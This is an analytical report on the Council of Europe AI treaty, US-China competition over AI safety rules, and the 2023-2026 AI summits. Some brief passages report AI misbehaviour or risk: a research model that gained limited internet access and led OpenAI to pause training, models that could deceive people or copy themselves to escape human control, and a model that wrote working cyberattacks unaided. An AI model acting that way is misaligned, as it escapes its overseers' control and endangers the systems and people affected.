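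The United States asked for the concession on companies. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators made clear from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for governments' use of AI. The Biden administration could give orders to federal agencies and set terms for their contractors, but Congress had not authorized it to regulate other companies' AI. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, written by the law firm Akin Gump before the final session, adds Israel to the group and reports that all five countries threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies.

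The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out, while the United States wanted it to exclude them unless a state opted in. The American approach largely prevailed, though the Commission won the requirement that every state declare its choice. Companies seem to have been satisfied some time before that, since far fewer of their representatives attended the main sessions after the July 2023 draft.

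The legal difference between the two models is smaller than one might expect from the dispute, because a state determined to exempt its companies could have done so under either. But opting out would have meant openly exempting them from a human rights treaty, which the US government wanted to avoid. The default also matters for governments with no strong view, many of which would probably have kept it.

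The two sides reversed roles on national security. The Commission insisted on the exemption because European Union countries regard security as a national responsibility and had not authorised the Commission to negotiate on it. These countries had also just obtained a similar exemption in the EU AI Act. United States officials opposed the exemption. They reasoned that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, might later want to join, and that a treaty covering security work would force those governments to accept limits on it or stay out. They also thought that democracies should not exempt their own security work if the treaty was to become a global standard.

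National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* also attributes the security exemption to the Commission, which demanded further exemptions for defence, law enforcement and research. The evidence for the American position is thinner because it comes from interviews held more than a year after the talks ended, with participants who had reason to present their own side favourably. The United States also gave way in the end.

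The security clause became looser in the final months. Three of the four options in the December draft exempted activities only if they protected "essential" security interests and complied with international law. The final version drops "essential" and replaces the legal condition with an understanding that the activities comply. But the fourth December option would have been looser still, letting each state take whatever measures "it determines are necessary".

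### The duties that remain

After all these exceptions, a party to the treaty must still:

- document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights
- give the people affected enough information to contest a decision, and a way to complain
- assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and require tests before first use where appropriate
- give an independent body the powers and resources to oversee compliance
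- report on its measures within two years, and regularly after that

If a welfare office uses AI to reject a disability benefit claim, the treaty requires that the claimant can find out enough about the system's role to challenge the decision and has an authority to complain to. Many countries already provide some of this through data protection law, and existing laws may be enough because the treaty lets a state "adopt or maintain" measures. The treaty does not create any new human rights. It could make the most difference in countries with few rules on how officials use AI.

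The treaty's enforcement is weak. The parties will hold a regular conference, which can make recommendations but cannot impose penalties. They must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and a government can leave the treaty at three months' notice. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each state gains by cheating on a rival that keeps its word, such a treaty would change very little. The treaty may have more effect through the courts. Stoyanova argues that its principles can guide the interpretation of existing human rights, and the European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other treaties when it decides cases.

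The treaty allows only one reservation, under which a federal state can accept obligations in line with its division of powers between central and regional governments. This reservation would suit the United States and Canada, but the treaty must still apply to the central government.

### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

By the end of June 2026, the treaty had 21 signatories, but only the European Union had ratified it. It did so on 15 May, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, and Albania became the latest signatory a month later. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union's ratification counts only towards the five. The treaty would enter into force more than three months after the fifth ratification. If that came on 10 January 2027, for instance, the treaty would enter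 into force on 1 May.

The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl), shows no ratification by the United Kingdom, France or Norway. Some websites nevertheless state that the treaty is already in force or soon will be. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) states in an August 2025 update that all three countries had ratified it and that it would take effect that November.

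The European Union signed the treaty on behalf of its 27 countries, and none of them, including France, appears separately in the list of signatories. A Council of Europe leaflet counts all the G7 countries as signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the European Union's signature. Fifteen Council of Europe members outside the European Union have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The three required ratifications by member states will have to come from this group unless more members sign.

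The treaty will be harder for outsiders to join than the Council's description of it as global suggests. A state that did not help negotiate it can join only after the treaty is in force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the existing parties, so any one party could keep China out. China's own organisation, WAICO, is meant to be open to any sovereign state.

Three signatories have declared how they will deal with private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The European Union will do the same for companies that sell or use AI systems on its territory, by enforcing its AI Act. Ukraine will instead take "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly had urged all member states to recognise that the treaty applied fully to companies, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI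 Treaty*.

The declarations could have different consequences for a company that uses AI to select job applicants. Norway has promised other parties that it will apply the treaty's requirements on records, complaints and risk assessment to such a company. Ukraine could adopt equally strict rules, but it could also publish voluntary guidance and argue that it had done enough. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart in practice, partly because even the stricter one leaves a state free to decide how to put broad principles into law. The European Union's promise is firmer mainly because a detailed law backs it, but for the same reason it adds little to what companies in the European Union already have to do.

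### Hollowed out from inside, or diluted to attract members

One explanation for the treaty's weakness is that the United States removed much of its substance. CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI*, a critical article from a research and advocacy group, argues that states outside the Council of Europe played a decisive role from the start. This argument is largely convincing on the treaty's coverage of companies. The early drafts covered them, but the United States objected, and the final text gave it most of what it wanted even though it had no vote.

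But this explains only one of the exemptions. Europeans insisted on the national security exemption, and the Council's statute excluded defence. Governments in general resisted detailed rules on research. The preference for broad principles dates from the 2020 study, before the real bargaining began, although the United States was already an observer on the committee that wrote it.

The other explanation is that negotiators accepted vague wording so that more countries would join, and there is good evidence that they did so deliberately. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many European Union countries, including France, Germany and Spain, thought broad participation more important than an ambitious text. They could accept a weaker treaty because the AI Act would bind companies in their own market whatever the treaty said.

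The concession did bring in signatures, including those of all five states that had reportedly threatened to stay away. But none of the five had ratified the treaty by June 2026, and Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the United States will do so under President Trump. Six of the eleven outside states that negotiated the treaty had not signed it. The only party so far is the European Union, which had wanted stricter rules for companies. The second explanation fits the negotiations better than the first, but most of the members the concession was meant to attract have yet to join.

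Neither forum shopping nor the race with China explains much of the treaty's exemptions. No other body was negotiating a general AI treaty, so the United States did not leave a stricter process to join the Council of Europe's. US officials also saw the treaty partly as a tool in their contest with China, which gave them a reason to want one. They resisted binding rules for companies mainly because their powers at home were limited. The race may matter more for ratification, because many governments have become more concerned with competitiveness and national security since the talks began.

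A stricter treaty would probably have had fewer signatories, but it might not have bound fewer states so far. If it had covered companies without exception, the European Union could still have ratified, and Norway might have followed. The United States and its four allies would have stayed out, but as of June 2026 they were not bound by the actual treaty either. The concession will be worthwhile if some of them ratify, or if the treaty gradually spreads as the Council's cybercrime convention did. How much it weakens the treaty will depend on governments like Ukraine's, which might have accepted a treaty that covered companies by default but had little reason to volunteer to cover them.

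## Whether United States-China competition has weakened safety rules, 2017 to 2026

The United States loosened several of its AI rules in 2025, and officials often gave international competition as the reason. China did not loosen its own rules in response, although it would have done so in a race to the bottom. In 2026, both countries moved to restrict their most capable models.

### China's 2017 plan and the American chip controls

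In July 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many Americans date the race from this plan. It also called for a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and security assessments by 2025, so the government evidently expected to regulate the industry while promoting it.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment and the most powerful AI training chips to China. ChatGPT appeared the next month, and DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats the two events as a double shock to Chinese developers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay that opposes the controls, traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the chips it needs. Researchers first proposed this to prevent anyone from misusing AI, but American officials came to see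 it as a way to slow China.

President Trump has applied the policy unevenly. His administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Even so, a government that thought it had to win the race to survive would probably not have made that deal.

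The chip controls did not relax any safety rule, and a longer lead could in principle give American developers more time to be careful. But the essay argues that the controls made shared rules harder to reach, because no global safety framework can work without China. Chinese suspicion of safety talks gives this argument some support. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain the country.

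### What Washington repealed, renamed and tried to override

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) recounts. Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered this policy.

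That June the government renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained about "censorship and regulations" introduced "under the guise of national security", a criticism of American politics rather than of China. The centre still tests AI models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its listed duties also include comparing American systems with those of adversaries and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the change as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name.

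The race is much more prominent in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July under the heading "Winning the Race". Asia Times quotes its opening argument that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan told agencies to remove rules that slow AI down, and to consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related funds. But it also recommended testing the most capable models for national security risks and funding research on how to understand and control them.

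Trump's allies in Congress also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and another attempt failed late that year. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports criticism of the attempts from both parties. Trump therefore issued an executive order on 11 December. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argues that American companies can win only if they are "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

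Under this order, a Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws in court, and states with "onerous" laws can lose part of their federal broadband money. The order itself cannot cancel a state law, which only Congress or a court can do. Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI.

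These decisions are the best evidence that the race has weakened American rules, and the removal of mandatory reporting was a real loss. Whether competition caused them is less clear. The December order's more specific complaints are that fifty sets of rules are expensive for start-ups, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that state laws force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. The only example it names is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which has very little to do with China. An administration that disliked regulation for domestic reasons might have made much the same decisions and cited China because it was the most persuasive argument available.

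### The restrictions of June 2026

Events in 2026 provide a rough test, since American policy changed direction while the rivalry continued. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Mythos. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks on them without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50.

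The White House postponed an order on advanced models in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The May draft had allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR Group, 2026). The National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. The order's text rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

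Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed one by other means. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign person access to Mythos or to Fable, a related model just released to the public. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply and switched off the most powerful version of Fable. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the directive an unprecedented application of export control law because it restricted the mere use of a model. The government withdrew the directive on 30 June. In the meantime, OpenAI had agreed under government pressure to release its GPT-5.6 models only to vetted users at first.

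MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, attributes these restrictions partly to a suspicion that people in China would use American models to attack American infrastructure. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), however, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese competitors a victory. Competition with China can evidently support either looser or tighter rules, depending on whether officials worry more about falling behind or about what a rival could do with their technology.

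But the June directive was a poor safety rule, because it required no tests or safeguards and an American citizen could in principle have gone on using the models as before. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), Trump also told the military and the intelligence agencies on 5 June to adopt AI faster, and replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject.

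### State laws and the bills in Congress

Three states went ahead with laws on the most capable models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the month that Trump issued his order against state laws, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

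| State law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits every year from 2028 |

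These laws mostly require companies to write down their own safety rules and report when something goes wrong. They do not set a level of danger at which a company must stop. They are still stricter than anything these states had before, and legislators passed them while the White House was insisting that such laws would make the United States lose the AI race to China.

Congress has moved more slowly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft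 with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

A country in a race to the bottom would refuse to consider that last power. But proposing a bill is easy, and most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Any of these bills would also need the signature of a president who has rejected compulsory licensing.

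### China's rules and what they cover

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, companies must also label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. A newer rule on AI companions bans virtual partners and family members for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

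Chinese regulators have also made concessions to industry. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version required only effective steps to improve its accuracy, and exempted research that companies do not offer to the public. These changes came in the months after ChatGPT's release, when Chinese commentators were asking how the country's developers could compete. The final companion rule likewise dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet. Chinese regulators seem to have faced a mild form of the pressure that critics see in Washington, but in each case China still ended up with more rules than before.

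A bigger difficulty is that "safety" in China includes the safety of the Communist Party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese approach are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that political requirements have increasingly entered the technical standards for generative AI. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests may comply with these standards and still help someone write malware. The number of Chinese rules is therefore a poor measure of how well they protect people from dangerous capabilities.

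Chinese officials and researchers have nevertheless begun to pay more attention to such dangers. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control in a framework that China's main AI standards body published in September 2025. The body issued a third version of the framework a year later. Chinese researchers published nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of the most capable models in the six months before May 2024, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Thorbecke reports that monthly output rose by roughly another 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

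More papers do not necessarily mean that companies behave more safely, and official interest is limited. In a report summarised by Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon.

China has also begun to restrict its own models. Many Chinese companies publish open weights, the files that let anyone download and run a model. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry was reportedly discussing export controls on open and closed models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing. China had introduced new controls by late October, but Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China* that they would not end open-weight releases.

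MacCarthy points out that Chinese leaders share American leaders' fear that the other side will use their best models to attack them. If the two countries imitated each other in 2026, they did so by adding restrictions. Those restrictions may do little for safety if they only keep foreigners out, but in a simple race to the bottom, we would expect both countries to remove restrictions.

### Safety practice at American and Chinese companies

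The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading AI companies. Seven reviewers took part in the summer 2026 edition. The highest possible score is 4.3, and "existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's:

| Company | Country | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
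|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The gap between two of the American companies, Anthropic and xAI, is larger, at 2.01 points, and xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Mistral scores lowest despite working under the strictest AI law of the three jurisdictions. Four of the eight companies the institute had also graded in December 2025 received lower grades in 2026, two of them American (OpenAI and xAI) and two Chinese (Z.ai and DeepSeek), and only Meta received a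 higher one.

The scores are a rough guide. The reviewers relied mainly on what companies publish, which makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected government regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. If so, China's rules have raised these companies' safety standards a little, from a very low level.

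Chinese assessments also show weak safety practices. Thorbecke notes that only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any model in the year before Concordia's 2026 report. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested AI coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the think tank publishes most of its test results without naming the companies, so customers cannot use them to choose a safer model.

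*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduced Concordia's own monitor in 2025. It follows 15 developers around the world. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. The indices could rise even if every company worked as hard on safety as before, because more capable models need better safeguards to remain equally safe.

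### Broken promises and unprompted pauses

Changes in a company's own promises are better evidence of whether competition lowered standards than a comparison at one moment, which cannot show whether standards fell. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own, but under its revised policy it promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework likewise lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. The institute concluded that such conditions encourage "a collective race to the bottom".

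This fits the theory better than anything the two governments did, because the companies wrote competition into the rules. But Anthropic's most important competitors, OpenAI and Google, are both American. Thorbecke observes that technology leaders often say China leaves them no choice, although the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. If that is right, these companies would have weakened their promises even without a close Chinese competitor, and a treaty with China would not by itself restore those promises.

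In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also expressed support. They would stop only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that outsiders could verify, and none offered to go first. A company might set these conditions because it sincerely feared being the only one to stop, or because it never expected them to be met.

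OpenAI then twice paused some of its work without waiting for others. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful actions. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains such models without live internet access and has a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

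These pauses are evidence against the idea that no company can stop while its rivals continue. However, OpenAI lost only a few weeks, and it was fixing specific failures that could have damaged its own business. A company might accept that delay and still refuse to stop for a year over a danger that was harder to demonstrate.

### Regulatory arbitrage in practice

Competition could also weaken rules through multinational companies. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that regulatory arbitrage could start a race to the bottom, but it gives no example of an AI company that has moved abroad to escape safety rules.

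According to Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold in *AI regulation*, a company that faces a new rule can comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity abroad and keep selling to the same customers. Google took the third option with Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where it could argue that copyright law allowed this, and Europeans could still use the service. But they find such evasion "relatively rare", partly because governments can extend their laws to work done abroad. For instance, after a court ruled that Microsoft need not hand over emails stored in Ireland, Congress changed the law to cover American companies' data wherever it is stored.

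Suppose complying with a rule costs a company 10 and moving the activity abroad costs 4. Moving saves 6 unless the government extends the rule to foreign activity, in which case the company pays both costs. If the chance of that is *q*, moving costs 4 + 10*q* on average, so it is cheaper than complying only when *q* is below 60%. The European Union's AI Act already applies to companies that sell AI in Europe wherever they are based, so *q* is close to 1 for most of its rules. Moving would then cost about 14, and the company could avoid the Act only by giving up its European customers.

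Companies have mostly threatened to leave places with strict AI rules rather than actually left. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation, although its main dispute was over data protection rather than AI safety.

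Lobbying has probably affected safety rules more than relocation has. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of California's current law, warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for protection from state laws, arguing that these laws could weaken America's lead over China. Both arguments appeal to competition, but only the second is about China, and OpenAI made both without relocating. New York's RAISE Act also became milder before it took effect. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, ten times the final maximum.

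### Why the European Union delayed its high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess people's credit or help control borders. Companies must manage risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

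At least four pressures could explain the delay:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Late technical standards | The standards that would tell companies how to comply missed their April 2025 deadline | The Commission refused a pause in July 2025, when they were already late |
| Lobbying by companies | In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay | They also wanted a delay for general-purpose models and did not get it |
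| Fear of falling behind | Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the Commission warned that Europe was lagging behind the United States and China | The duties on the most capable models kept their original dates |
| American trade pressure | In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies | The delay also helps European banks, employers and manufacturers |

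The delay of the standards was a practical problem that would have existed without any race. The Commission's November 2025 proposal made the start of the duties depend on when the standards were ready, with the new dates as a final limit. Companies can comply without standards, but they have to guess what regulators will accept, so some postponement was likely even without lobbying.

Still, the delay in the standards does not fully explain why the Commission ruled out a pause in July and proposed one in November. It may have become obvious by then that the standards would not be ready in time. But the companies' letter, Draghi's call in September to pause the high-risk rules and Trump's threat all came within the same few months, so the timing does not show which mattered most. The case that trade pressure was decisive is the weakest. Lutnick was still demanding changes to Europe's digital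 rules a few days after the Commission published its proposal, which suggests that the proposal had not given Washington what it wanted.

The Commission's choice of what to delay is more informative, because the European Union kept its rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which are mostly what the United States and China are competing over. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned apps that create fake nude images.

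Late standards and the wider campaign to make European business more competitive explain this combination better than fear of losing a race to build the most powerful AI. Competition played a part, but Europe is competing with American companies at least as much as with Chinese ones. Because of the delay, people whom an algorithm rejects for a job or a loan will lack the Act's safeguards for 16 more months.

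### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some researchers think the idea of a race does harm even if no race is clearly under way. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished between the dangers of describing AI as a race, of racing and of somebody winning. The description alone can make careful discussion look like weakness and turn a possible partner into an enemy. If leaders believe it and start to race, they may neglect safety and increase the risk of war. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh suggested that researchers instead present AI as a shared project with shared benefits.

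*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues that there was little evidence of a Chinese government drive to build superintelligence first. It describes the race as largely an American story that helped companies resist regulation, and that could come true if China came to believe it. The Cairo Review essay similarly calls the arms race a "self-fulfilling prophecy". It notes that Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that a race with China could create a "perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but later, as the head of Anthropic, supported beating China to artificial general intelligence.

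The record since 2018 supports part of this argument. American officials used the race to justify removing rules, and the chip controls gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. But China added labelling rules and published more safety research as the race talk in Washington grew louder in 2025, which is evidence against the claim that such talk makes the other side reckless. Chinese leaders may have reacted mainly to the chip controls, and much less to what American politicians said.

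The main reply is that the gap between the two countries matters however people describe it. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of China's advanced AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and calls them a serious and growing threat. A country that has a model like Mythos some months before its rival can repair its own software first, or break into the rival's, so it can benefit without superintelligence or a permanent lead. A government that ignored this because race talk is unhealthy would be neglecting its duty.

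Both sides can be right. A dangerous gap is a good reason to test models early, protect them from theft and fix vulnerable software, but a much weaker reason to stop making companies report their test results, since a government that wants to stay ahead also needs to know what its own country's models can do. Supporters of an American lead sometimes answer that the leader can be more careful. The 2013 race model supports this, at least when both competitors know who is ahead. But the leader has to give up some of its lead to improve safety, and the four American companies with the highest safety scores have all weakened their promises to pause.

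## Safety summits and United Nations bodies, 2023 to 2026

Rivals can reassure each other more easily if they take part in the same talks. Since 2023, governments have tried to bring the United States and China together on AI through four summits and two new United Nations bodies. None of these can make binding rules, so countries give up very little by taking part. Even so, the two countries have endorsed the same summit declaration only twice, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in New Delhi in 2026.

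### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union and the 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that these models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns.

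The governments promised to study these risks together and to develop their own policies, which they accepted might differ. Nobody had to test a model or pass a law. On the second day, a smaller group discussed how governments and companies could work together on safety tests. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or laboratories, but not China.

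South Korea and Britain chaired the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three documents agreed there. Ten countries and the European Union signed both the leaders' declaration and an annex on safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement, which went well beyond the Bletchley Declaration by describing models that could help terrorists make biological weapons, or deceive people and copy themselves to escape human control. The ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit.

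China signed none of the three. All of Bletchley's other supporters except Brazil and Ireland signed the ministers' statement, as did Mexico and New Zealand. China's absence may be due as much to whom the hosts invited as to what Beijing would have accepted, particularly for the leaders' documents.

Companies made the most specific promises in Seoul. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they agreed to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The original signatories included one Chinese company, Zhipu, now called Z.ai. But by early 2026, several signatories had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute IAPS.

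### The Hiroshima code and the network of safety institutes

Two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, written through its Hiroshima Process. To reinforce the code, the G7 devised a framework for companies to report how they manage risks. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) recounts that the OECD launched this framework at the Paris summit in February 2025.

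The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but its leaders did not mention the Hiroshima Process in the texts they adopted at Évian the next month. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders focused on child safety, supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Because China had no part in writing the code, the code was never a likely basis for trust between China and the United States.

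The Seoul summit also led to a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, but China did not join. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported the agreement to launch the network. In the Seoul annex, governments proposed that the institutes share information about models, build tests together and monitor safety incidents.

In late 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "Safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name, and the United States had removed "Safety" from its institute's name in June. Measurement and evaluation were already among the network's tasks, so the new name does not prove that the work changed. Brookings reported in March 2026 that the renamed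 American centre was still convening the network. The members probably preserved their technical cooperation by dropping a word that Washington had come to dislike.

### Paris, where the United States and Britain refused

France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to open models, energy use, jobs and access for poorer countries. China was among the 58 countries that endorsed the final statement, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), one short paragraph covers safety. The signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

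US Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." According to Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back. The Law Gazette reported that the United States did not sign the statement and declined to explain why.

Britain also refused, apparently for the opposite reason. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the statement but had wanted more practical clarity about global governance and a better answer to the "harder questions around national security".

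### The New Delhi paradox

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in the series held in a developing country. The hosts wanted to spread the benefits of AI, especially in health, education and farming. The event drew 300,000 people, and Brookings described it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. The United States, China, Russia and Britain all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that the number of endorsers rose from 88 to 91 within days.

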